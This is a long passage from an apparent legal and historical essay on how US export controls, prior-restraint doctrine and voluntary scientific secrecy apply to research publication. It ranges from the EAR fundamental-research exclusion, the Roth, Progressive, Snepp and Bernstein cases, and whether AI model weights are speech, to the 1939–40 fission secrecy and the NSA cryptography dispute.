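A patent check doesn't turn research into controlled technology if the check has no other purpose and delays the paper only temporarily. The regulations don't say how many days count as temporary. A sponsor may also check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor provided. This check leaves the researchers free to publish their own findings.

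If the sponsor may withhold the results themselves, they lose their status as fundamental research, even if the sponsor never withholds them. They regain that status once the restriction expires or the sponsor lifts it.

The rule is more lenient about government review than about company review. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres can go through their employer's review and still count as intending to publish, even if the reviewer can stop a paper. University research loses the exclusion when a company that pays for it has the same power. The exclusion also covers people who voluntarily submit their work to government review, if they then release it in line with the outcome. An older summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* described the exclusion more strictly, as available only to research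 free of any government prepublication review. A laboratory that relied on that summary today might refuse a review that would not affect its eligibility for the exclusion.

### When researchers change their minds

Research results can begin outside the EAR and come under it later. Under Note 2 to section 734.8(a), once a researcher, institution or company decides to restrict results it could have published or keep them proprietary, they become subject to the EAR without any official reclassifying them, provided they are otherwise within its scope. For example, if a company decides to keep a manufacturing recipe secret, an engineer may need a licence to e-mail it abroad the next day.

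The note applies to the embargo in the hypothetical company's calculation. A company that holds back a paper for six months to preserve its lead, rather than to protect a patent, has probably made the result proprietary for that time, and the exclusion returns only when the embargo ends. If the method is on the control list, the company may need licences for some of its own foreign engineers during the wait. The calculation left out this problem, which immediate publication would have avoided.

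### Colleagues from abroad

Those engineers matter because of the "deemed export" rule, under which a company or university that releases technology or source code to a foreign person is exporting it to that person's country. The release can happen through a conversation, an e-mail or a look at equipment that reveals how the technology works. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

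Under the EAR, the relevant country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US permanent residents and people granted asylum by the United States are not foreign persons. A laboratory that sorts its staff by birthplace will wrongly restrict some people and wrongly clear others, and may also break anti-discrimination law.

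The deemed-export rule never applies to most university scientists, because the exclusion for fundamental research covers what they learn from one another during the work. The Corson panel worried less about papers than about the know-how that visitors acquire by taking part in research, yet the EAR exempts that know-how too, as long as it arises from the research and everyone is free to publish it. To keep visitors from acquiring this know-how, officials would have to restrict who takes part, which is what the new funding conditions do.

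### One coating under four contracts

Suppose a university laboratory is developing a coating process that helps jet-engine blades withstand higher temperatures. The work is applied, and airlines and air forces would both want it. The process is on the Commerce Control List, and sending it to China requires a licence. One doctoral student in the laboratory is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence. Whether she may see the unpublished results depends on the research contract.

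| What the contract provides | Are the unpublished results excluded from the EAR? | May the student see them without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Yes | Yes |
| A 60-day check for patentable inventions | Yes | Yes |
| The sponsor may veto publication | No | No |
| No foreign team members | It depends on who imposed the ban | The contract keeps her off the project in any case |

With no restriction, the student can run the experiments, read everyone's notes and take home what she has learned. The patent check doesn't change this, because it delays the paper by two months at most and the sponsor can't use that time to decide that the process is too valuable to publish.

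From the day the university accepts the sponsor's veto, her supervisor needs a licence before explaining the process to her. If the sponsor later waives the veto, the licence requirement ends. If the laboratory lawfully publishes part of the process in the meantime, he or she needs a licence only for the rest, regardless of the contract's terms.

The ban on foreign team members is the hardest to classify. A private sponsor that imposes it on security grounds has asked the researchers to accept a national-security restriction, so the results fail the definition of fundamental research. That affects people the contract may never mention, such as a visiting German engineer who asks over lunch how the coating is going. (Whether that answer would need a licence depends on the control list's rules for Germany.)

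A special note applies when a federal agency funds the research and imposes specific national-security controls, such as limits on the participation of non-citizens. The results still qualify as fundamental research if the researchers have satisfied all such controls and are free to publish without restriction. The note also covers research for which the government can withhold permission to publish. Those results regain their status as fundamental research once the researchers have met the condition and can publish. A general reminder in a grant that export laws exist, or that the government may classify information, does not affect this status.

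Berkeley Lab advises that a project loses its exclusion if it restricts team members by citizenship. This advice is therefore simpler than the rule for federally funded work. It is also safer, because scientists who follow it only forgo some contracts and avoid the risk of committing an offence by misreading the note.

The Corson panel proposed that kind of ban as a way to keep gray-area research otherwise open, but under the present rules a clause imposing one can take the research out of the open category. The panel also proposed a 60-day government review without power to order changes. That review would probably not affect the research's open status, since the researchers would remain free to publish.

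The example leaves open how export control applies under the new funding conditions. A rule against working with employees of listed institutions looks like a limit on which "categories of persons" may take part, and the note covers such limits as well as limits on citizenship. If BIS reads the rule that way, a university that breaks NSF's or the Defense Department's collaboration rules could lose its grant, and the research might also lose its exclusion from export control.

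### Exceptions for encryption and firearms

Certain encryption software and computer files for producing guns remain subject to the EAR even after they are published, according to the eCFR text of section 734.7. For example, a file that is ready to load into a machine and make a firearm's frame or receiver is still subject to the EAR after someone posts it where anyone in the world can get it.

Encryption software has had special treatment since 1996, when President Clinton moved civilian encryption products from the arms list to the Commerce Department's list. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) included official answers to researchers' questions about publications and conferences, but those answers did not apply to the transferred encryption software. Under the current rules, a printed book of encryption source code is not controlled, but the same code on a disk remains subject to the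 Export Administration Regulations. Posting the code on a website that people abroad can reach may count as an export.

In practice the exception is much narrower than it sounds. Publicly available encryption source code is free of control if its publisher meets some further conditions. Since 2021 the main one has been to notify the government by e-mail where the code uses non-standard cryptography, and most open-source projects use standard methods. The difference between the book and the disk is hard to defend on security grounds, since anyone can type the book in, but it has a constitutional history. (AI model weights appear in the same part of the EAR, and their status is a separate dispute.)

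### Weapons research and the Roth case

The State Department controls weapons and related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The ITAR also exempts fundamental research, but only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company's own laboratory can't use the exemption, however freely it publishes. Federally funded research loses the exemption if specific controls on access and dissemination apply to the results, and the ITAR has no equivalent of the EAR's note that restores the status of results once researchers comply. The ITAR also takes into account every country where a person holds or has ever held citizenship, so the engineer treated as Canadian under the EAR is also treated as Iranian under the ITAR.

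If the coating process were specifically for a fighter jet's engine, these rules would probably apply to the laboratory. John Reece Roth, a university professor, was criminally prosecuted under them.

Roth was a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company with ties to the university, had an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators for drones. These devices use electrically charged gas to control the flow of air over a wing. Roth worked on the project under a subcontract and gave two of his assistants, a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student, access to project data without a licence. In 2006 he travelled to China with project documents. A jury convicted him in 2008, and the court sentenced him to four years in prison.

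In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld Roth's convictions. It rejected his argument that the data did not yet qualify as defence data because the project was still at a testing stage. The law punishes only wilful violations, and the court held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the State Department's munitions list. There was strong evidence that he knew his conduct was unlawful, since the university's export-control officer had warned him.

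Universities often cite the Roth case to warn professors against assuming that campus research is open research. It supports that warning, since some of the illegal exports took place in Tennessee, between a supervisor and his own students, in what would have been ordinary teaching on another project. But the case is poor evidence of where fundamental research ends. The project had come to the university from a defence contractor with restrictions attached, and the appeal depended on the nature of the data and what Roth knew. A scientist with an unrestricted grant, or one who honestly misread an ambiguous contract, would be in a very different position.

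### The test by purpose

Most other industrial countries use a different rule to decide when research is controlled. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States, to coordinate controls on arms and dual-use technology. It is not legally binding, so each member implements its lists through national law. The European Union implements them through Regulation 2021/821. Both texts exempt technology "in the public domain", which means that someone has made it available without restrictions on its further dissemination. This is almost the same as the American definition of "published". Both also exempt "basic scientific research", which is where they differ from the American rule.

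Basic scientific research is experimental or theoretical work done principally to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts. It must not be "primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The definition includes no test of whether the researchers ordinarily publish, and a contract that forbids publication doesn't change the purpose of the work.

The coating project would fail this test, because its practical aim is a better engine blade. Once the paper is published, its contents can be shared freely under both European and American rules. Before publication, a European laboratory may need a licence to send the draft or its data to a partner in China, even if its contract does not restrict publication, while an American laboratory with the same contract does not need one. Know-how left out of the paper also stays controlled in Europe, because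 it is neither public nor basic research. In Europe, the manuscript itself can need a licence, as when the Dutch government required an export licence for a paper on the H5N1 influenza virus.

| Project, if the technology is on the control list | US rules (EAR) | Wassenaar and EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Applied and already published | Free | Free for what is in the paper |
| Applied and unpublished, with freedom to publish | Free | Controlled |
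| Basic and unpublished, with a sponsor's veto | Controlled | Free |
| Applied and unpublished, with a sponsor's veto | Controlled | Controlled |

European law is not stricter in every respect. A physicist who studies the behaviour of hot metal surfaces out of curiosity, under a contract that lets a company suppress the results, is outside the European controls and inside the American ones. The EU also has no general deemed-export rule. Its controls apply when technology leaves the EU's customs territory, including by e-mail, so a supervisor in Delft can usually explain the coating to a Chinese student in the laboratory without a licence. (Special rules on technical assistance apply when the knowledge is meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.)

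The American test is easier to apply than one based on the purpose of the research. An administrator can read a contract and see whether it contains a veto over publication, but research often has mixed purposes. An official would have to guess at the primary aim of Pasteur's work, for example. Officials sometimes look at how close the work is to a working product, which helps at the extremes but doesn't settle the question for much of engineering and medicine.

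But the American test is also easier to satisfy deliberately. A team working on a sensitive process can stay outside the EAR by keeping its right to publish, however useful the process would be to a foreign air force. If the government objects, its remedy under the 1985 directive is classification, which isn't available for work that a private laboratory did for itself. The American rules on fundamental research therefore don't control a sensitive applied result from a privately funded laboratory that wants to publish it. The European definition does cover that result, but it also means that much harmless engineering requires a licence.

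## Can a government compel review before publication?

The Dutch government was able to demand an export licence for a virologist's manuscript. In the United States, the First Amendment to the Constitution would be an obstacle to demanding one for an ordinary scientific paper, because it bars the government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. American lawyers call an order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication a "prior restraint", and courts presume it unconstitutional. The US government has still required review of nuclear designs, patent applications, the writings of its own staff and computer code, with varying success in court.

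### The presumption against prior restraint

A government can punish some speech, such as libel, after publication much more easily than it can prevent its publication. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a case about encryption code, the Ninth Circuit explained the particular dangers of licensing. Writers who need an official's approval start to censor themselves, and an official who abuses this power can easily hide the abuse.

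In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said the government could block publication only in a few exceptional cases, such as to keep the sailing dates of troopships secret in wartime. Forty years later, it refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decisions on Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that disclosing the papers would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Later courts have used his words as a test in national-security cases.

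The Supreme Court has also set conditions for systems that make people apply for permission. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and the applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a judge. The censor, rather than the applicant, must go to court and prove that the ban is justified, although judges disagree about whether this last condition applies to every licensing system.

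In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that scientists have the same First Amendment protection as novelists and politicians, and that a temporary restraint is still a prior restraint. The government conceded that it could not make scientists seek approval to publish preliminary results from research it had not funded. It therefore needs some special ground to compel review, such as the subject of the work or a promise by the author.

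### Restricted data and the hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reaches further than Executive Order 13526, which doesn't cover work people do independently of the government. The Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that officials have removed from the category. Restricted data is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen works it out from library books, so lawyers call it "born secret".

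The Act forbids people to disclose restricted data if they have reason to believe the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a court to stop them. It doesn't require every author to submit manuscripts for review, but authors who fear prosecution have a strong reason to ask the government before they publish.

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent it to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that a significant part was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine decided to publish the article unchanged, and the government sued.

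Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped publication with a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He explained his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and get a weapon sooner. The magazine argued that the information was already public. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written about the bomb, swore that the design concepts in the manuscript were not in the public literature, and Warren agreed.

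Warren thought the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers because those papers were historical and the government had shown little more than that they might embarrass it. Here Congress had also prohibited the disclosure by statute, though Warren said he would have issued the injunction even without it. He gave the most weight to the consequences of a mistake. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, a later court could correct the error, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

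That reasoning is hard to limit, because if the imagined disaster is large enough, even a small chance of it will outweigh a certain loss of free speech. Stewart's test requires near certainty of harm. Warren held that the government had met that test too, but in several of his findings he stated only what the article "could" do for another country.

Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered the parties an alternative review by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, who would try to agree on which passages to remove. The Federation of American Scientists, which had urged the magazine to consider the damage the article could do, had suggested an out-of-court settlement, but the parties did not reach one.

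The injunction lasted about six months, until other newspapers published the secret information and the government abandoned the case (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive Inc*). The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. The Corson panel's last condition for controlling research, that nobody else is likely to release it, was not met.

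Because of the withdrawal, no appeals court ruled on whether the government may suppress a weapon design that a private person has worked out from public sources. Judge Warren did block a technical article under the Atomic Energy Act, but his was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Inventors submit to government review when they apply for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of an interested agency, such as the Navy or the Department of Energy, can determine that publishing an invention would harm national security. The Commissioner for Patents must then issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). No judge has to approve the order first.

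While a secrecy order lasts, the Patent Office will neither publish the application nor grant the patent. The inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). An inventor who discloses it anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison. Inventors who obey the order can claim compensation. Each order lasts one year, but PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms* notes that the office can renew it annually.

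At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the latest official count, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
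| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The number of new secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, and the Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders. The total grows because the government rescinds few orders. Some last for decades, and the Patent Office said in 2018 that it had no record of a patent on any of the inventions it released that year (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

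Most secrecy orders concern inventions the government had some part in developing. The last column counts the others, known as "John Doe" orders, which the Federation of American Scientists calls "constitutionally suspect" because they restrain the speech of a private citizen or business. There were none in 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, puts the number at 18 for fiscal 2025, a year the official table doesn't yet cover.

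A secrecy order withholds both the public description and the temporary monopoly that a patent normally brings. But the Act applies only to inventions that someone has tried to patent. Scientists who publish a paper without seeking a patent don't go through this review, so they are less exposed to censorship than inventors who seek a patent to earn income from a discovery.

### Review by agreement

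An author can also agree to submit work for review, and that agreement is very hard to escape for government employees with access to secrets. Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968 and signed a promise not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. After resigning, he wrote *Decent Interval*, a book on the fall of Saigon, and published it in 1977 without submitting it for review. The government sued him but conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

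In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that Snepp, a former CIA officer, had broken a duty of trust by publishing his book without the agency's review, and it gave the government all his profits from the book. The Court reasoned that the CIA, not a former officer, should judge whether anything in the book was harmful. It added in a footnote that the agency could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without a signed agreement. Three justices dissented, objecting that the majority seemed unaware it was enforcing a prior restraint.

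The lifelong duty that the Department of Defense places on its staff rests on the same principle. A scientist in a military laboratory has far less protection than a university scientist who wants to publish the same finding.

The government tried to extend this kind of control to university researchers. In 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute offered two institutions contracts worth about $1.5 million each for five years of research on an artificial heart. The contracts required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a claim, which the officer had another 60 days to decide. The decision was final unless they sued.

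Stanford University objected to the clause, so the institute withdrew the contract and gave it to St. Louis University, which apparently did not object. Stanford sued. Months before the judgment in Stanford's case, the Supreme Court ruled in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) that the government could forbid staff in federally funded family-planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients. The government could argue that its power to decide what its money buys extends to what its researchers say.

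Greene rejected the argument for two reasons. The clinic staff in *Rust* could still speak freely about abortion outside the funded project, but Stanford's researchers could not discuss their results anywhere, even on their own time or with other money. *Rust* also made an exception for universities, where conditions on speech must not be vague or too broad. The Stanford clause let an officer block findings that "could create erroneous conclusions which might threaten public health or safety", or that might have adverse effects on the agency itself. Greene asked who would decide that a conclusion was erroneous, and whether damage to a reputation could count as an adverse effect. He thought a prudent researcher would publish only what the officer had cleared. He ordered the government to award Stanford the contract without the clause.

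The government had also argued that it could have hired the scientists as employees, so a lighter restriction on a contractor should be acceptable. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia pointed out that the same could be said of almost any activity the government pays for. Together, the two cases suggest that the government can enforce a promise of review against someone it has trusted with its secrets, but can't demand that promise merely because it funds the work.

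Even after the Stanford ruling, the government may be able to require review by contract. The ruling comes from a single trial court, and its second reason might not apply to a clause that covered only clearly defined secrets. Stanford accepted the contract's limits on releasing patients' personal details and proprietary information. The ruling also helps only those who object, since no judge would have considered the clause if Stanford had signed as readily as St. Louis University did.

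### Export licences for encryption code

By the 1990s some cryptographers had tried voluntary review, but the export rules on encryption were compulsory, and they applied even to work done without government funding or secrets. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in less than four printed pages of source code, and later in English instructions that restated the code. Source code is what programmers write and read, and a compiler turns it into object code for a computer to run.

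When Daniel Bernstein asked whether he could publish his encryption algorithm, Snuffle, the State Department answered that it was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three versions. The department exempted the paper only after he sued. When control of civilian encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department in 1996, Bernstein continued his case against its Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

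In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, because source code lets cryptographers state a method precisely enough for others to test. The government argued that it was controlling what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority rejected the view that even a little "direct functionality" would remove the protection the code would otherwise have.

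After finding that the code was expression, the panel tested the licensing system against the *Freedman* conditions. Officials had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. They could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the final decision. The panel struck the rules down as a prior restraint. It stressed that its holding was narrow, noting that much software is not expressive and taking no position on object code. The government had not argued that Snuffle posed an immediate danger to the nation, so the panel did not need to apply Stewart's test.

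Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, saw source code mainly as a tool because most people who obtain encryption code want to use it to encrypt their messages, not to read it. He thought Bernstein might still have a claim about his own academic work, but not one that could invalidate the rules for everyone.

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing the opinion, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The rehearing never produced a decision, so the best-known American ruling on code as speech has no legal force, although other courts have cited its reasoning.

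The appeals ruling that still stands is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but an electronic version might need one if it contained the same code. The trial judge held that the First Amendment did not protect the code because it was more functional than expressive.

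The Sixth Circuit reversed the district judge's ruling. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because code is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". The judges compared it with a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Courts consider the code's function later, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government must then show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them.

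Junger had won on the principle, but the court had not yet decided whether he could post his code on his website. The Commerce Department had amended its encryption rules while the appeal was pending, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new version. According to Camp's *Code as Speech*, a third case over the export of encryption code, brought by Philip Karn, also returned to a lower court because the law had changed. None of the three cases ended with a lasting ruling that requiring an export licence for source code is unconstitutional.

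Code that counts as speech can still be restricted. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment covers a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the code did.

### Are model weights speech?

A developer who posts a model's weights publishes a file of numbers that anyone can download. If that is speech, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, or something close to one, and the government would have to justify it and provide deadlines and access to a judge. Otherwise, the government can regulate the file much as it would a machine part. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, told the Commerce Department that the government might need to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

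Law professor Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are working machinery. Programmers write source code partly for one another, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't understand by reading, and people download them to run the model. He repeats law professor Orin Kerr's objection to the *Junger* opinion that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If conveying information about itself were enough to make an object expression, every object would qualify.

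Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. A ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, though most people use models on a company's servers and never need the weights. The First Amendment would cover releasing weights as a protest against regulation, but the government could still win if its reasons were important and unrelated to the message.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Paradis (2024) distinguishes instructions from data. He argues that the government has some freedom to regulate the instructions, which are the algorithms that run a model. The weights, he says, are data that encode a vast collection of human writing. People choose what goes into the collection and how much each part counts, so a model trained only on one news channel's transcripts will answer differently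 from one trained on a rival's. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expressive.

He doesn't see it as a problem that no person can read the numbers, because nobody can read the etchings on a compact disc or the raw data of a digital photograph either, and both carry protected speech. In his view, a law against publishing a language model's weights must meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule. He limits the claim to models trained on language and assumes that a model of protein folding has only the protection of scientific data. He also accepts that governments can regulate dangerous uses.

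Paradis is right that people's inability to read weights doesn't settle the matter. But a model produces text that nobody chose, unlike a disc, which plays a song that someone decided to record, and he concedes that weights don't convey particular ideas the way a sentence does. His argument is also strongest against laws aimed at a model's opinions. A rule against releasing the weights of models that can break into computers would still let developers train on text from any news channel they like.

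The encryption cases help supporters of open weights less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. Both courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code was protected, partly because it had no evidence that cryptographers used it to express anything. Snuffle also couldn't encrypt a message as submitted, because Bernstein had left out a necessary component, whereas anyone with suitable hardware and software can run a released model.

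Weights have a stronger claim to protection than object code in one respect. A programmer who may not publish object code can convey the same ideas by publishing the source code, but a model has no readable original. Researchers who want to study how it works need the weights themselves, along with tools for analysing them. A court that saw evidence of such research might follow *Junger* and protect the weights as speech, but then place great emphasis on what they do. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that safety rules could survive such a review, since courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on source code, which it considers far more expressive than "opaque model weights".

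No court has decided whether publishing model weights is speech, so none has decided how strong the government's reasons would have to be, or whether a licence requirement for weights would need the *Freedman* safeguards. The Supreme Court has not ruled on source code either. In April 2026, Trevino and Nikolich were still exploring whether the First Amendment protects weights in *Securing the Weights* (2026). One judge has doubted that a chatbot's text is speech, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues against that view. But a model's output and its weights are different things, and a court could protect either without the other.

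The legal position of a developer whose model finds software flaws therefore depends on whether it wants to release a paper, the training code or the weights. An official who tried to require a license for the paper would face the full presumption against prior restraint. The First Amendment protects the training source code in the Sixth Circuit and probably elsewhere, though a court might still uphold a restriction on it. No court has ruled on weights, so the developer would have to bring the first case.

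## What happened when scientists agreed to review before publication?

American courts make it hard for a government to demand scientists' manuscripts, so people who feared the effects of publishing a result have usually had to ask scientists to limit what they publish. In 1939, physicists asked one another to withhold uranium research from publication. Around 1980, an intelligence agency asked cryptographers for their papers, and in 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams of virologists to leave out part of theirs. The scientists could refuse all these requests, although in the last two cases governments also used powers to compel them.

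### Uranium, 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about nuclear weapons since 1933, when nobody knew how to make one. He patented his ideas about chain reactions and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that British physicists distrusted him for this because they suspected he wanted to make money, which in Dasgupta and David's terms would make him a technologist.

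Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he learned that scientists had split the uranium nucleus. A chain reaction was possible if each split nucleus released enough neutrons to split at least one more. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!"

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also working on fission. In *The Intellectual Migration* he recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter Weart describes was more tentative. In it Szilard wrote that steps should perhaps be taken, and that he would cable if anyone agreed on them. No cable had come by March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

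Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. They finished writing it up on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers.

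Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed to take part, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. A rival group in Washington also agreed, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was involved in the plan.

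Joliot refused. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history, the apparent reason was a letter already printed in the *Physical Review*. The French cable instead cited a press release about the Washington group's work, which concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron. Joliot's colleagues later remembered other reasons, including his belief in the international fellowship of scientists. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. If others published first, the French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power.

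On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. Physicists in Germany wrote two separate letters to the authorities about uranium, and a British physicist decided to warn his government. The Columbia papers also went to press.

### The physicists' committee, 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States continued. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act on secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing before they had established their reputations. The committee did nothing, but an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

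At first scientists agreed to review before publication one paper at a time. Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. In May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could undergo fission. Turner hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb.

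Then the *Physical Review* of 15 June carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Both were capable physicists, but they had not connected their work with fission. Authors can hold back a dangerous result only if they recognise that it is dangerous.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. The official history dates his proposal to April, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium and, on his own initiative, wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by post for comment,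 cleared the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Only a limited number of researchers could read the withheld papers. Breit had told the editors that he expected to publish these eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. This was more than a year before the United States entered the war, and the government was not involved. The government later took over the research and imposed its own secrecy. Turner's paper appeared in 1946.

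### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

People who defend the physicists' restraint often point to graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a common form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But he kept it secret when George Pegram, the senior physicist who had settled the question of secrecy at Columbia the year before, asked him to.

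Later that year German physicists measured carbon for themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart writes that if the American figure had appeared in print, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

The historian Mark Walker has given reasons to doubt even that. By his account, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and army officials preferred heavy water because they expected sufficiently pure graphite to cost too much. If so, some Germans already knew what an American paper would have revealed, though it might still have persuaded the officials to pay for purer graphite. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have needed a large industrial effort to build a plutonium bomb, and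 the German army decided against such an effort in 1942.

The secret affected Germany's enemies too. The French physicists who escaped to England had already settled on heavy water, the British followed them, and Soviet scientists did not at first take carbon seriously. This supports part of the claim, since several competent groups without the American figure neglected carbon, which worked. So the secret may well have slowed a German reactor, but there is little reason to think it prevented a German bomb.

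### Cryptography, 1977–1982

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s, university researchers began devising strong encryption methods, and the agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break or learn how weak their existing ones were. The agency's equipment also stayed in use for decades, so a published paper could make machines less secure when the agency had no plans to replace them.

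In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, scheduled a symposium with several papers on the new methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that the speakers and the society might be breaking arms export law. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The society went ahead, and professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would defend them. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), an appendix to the Corson report.

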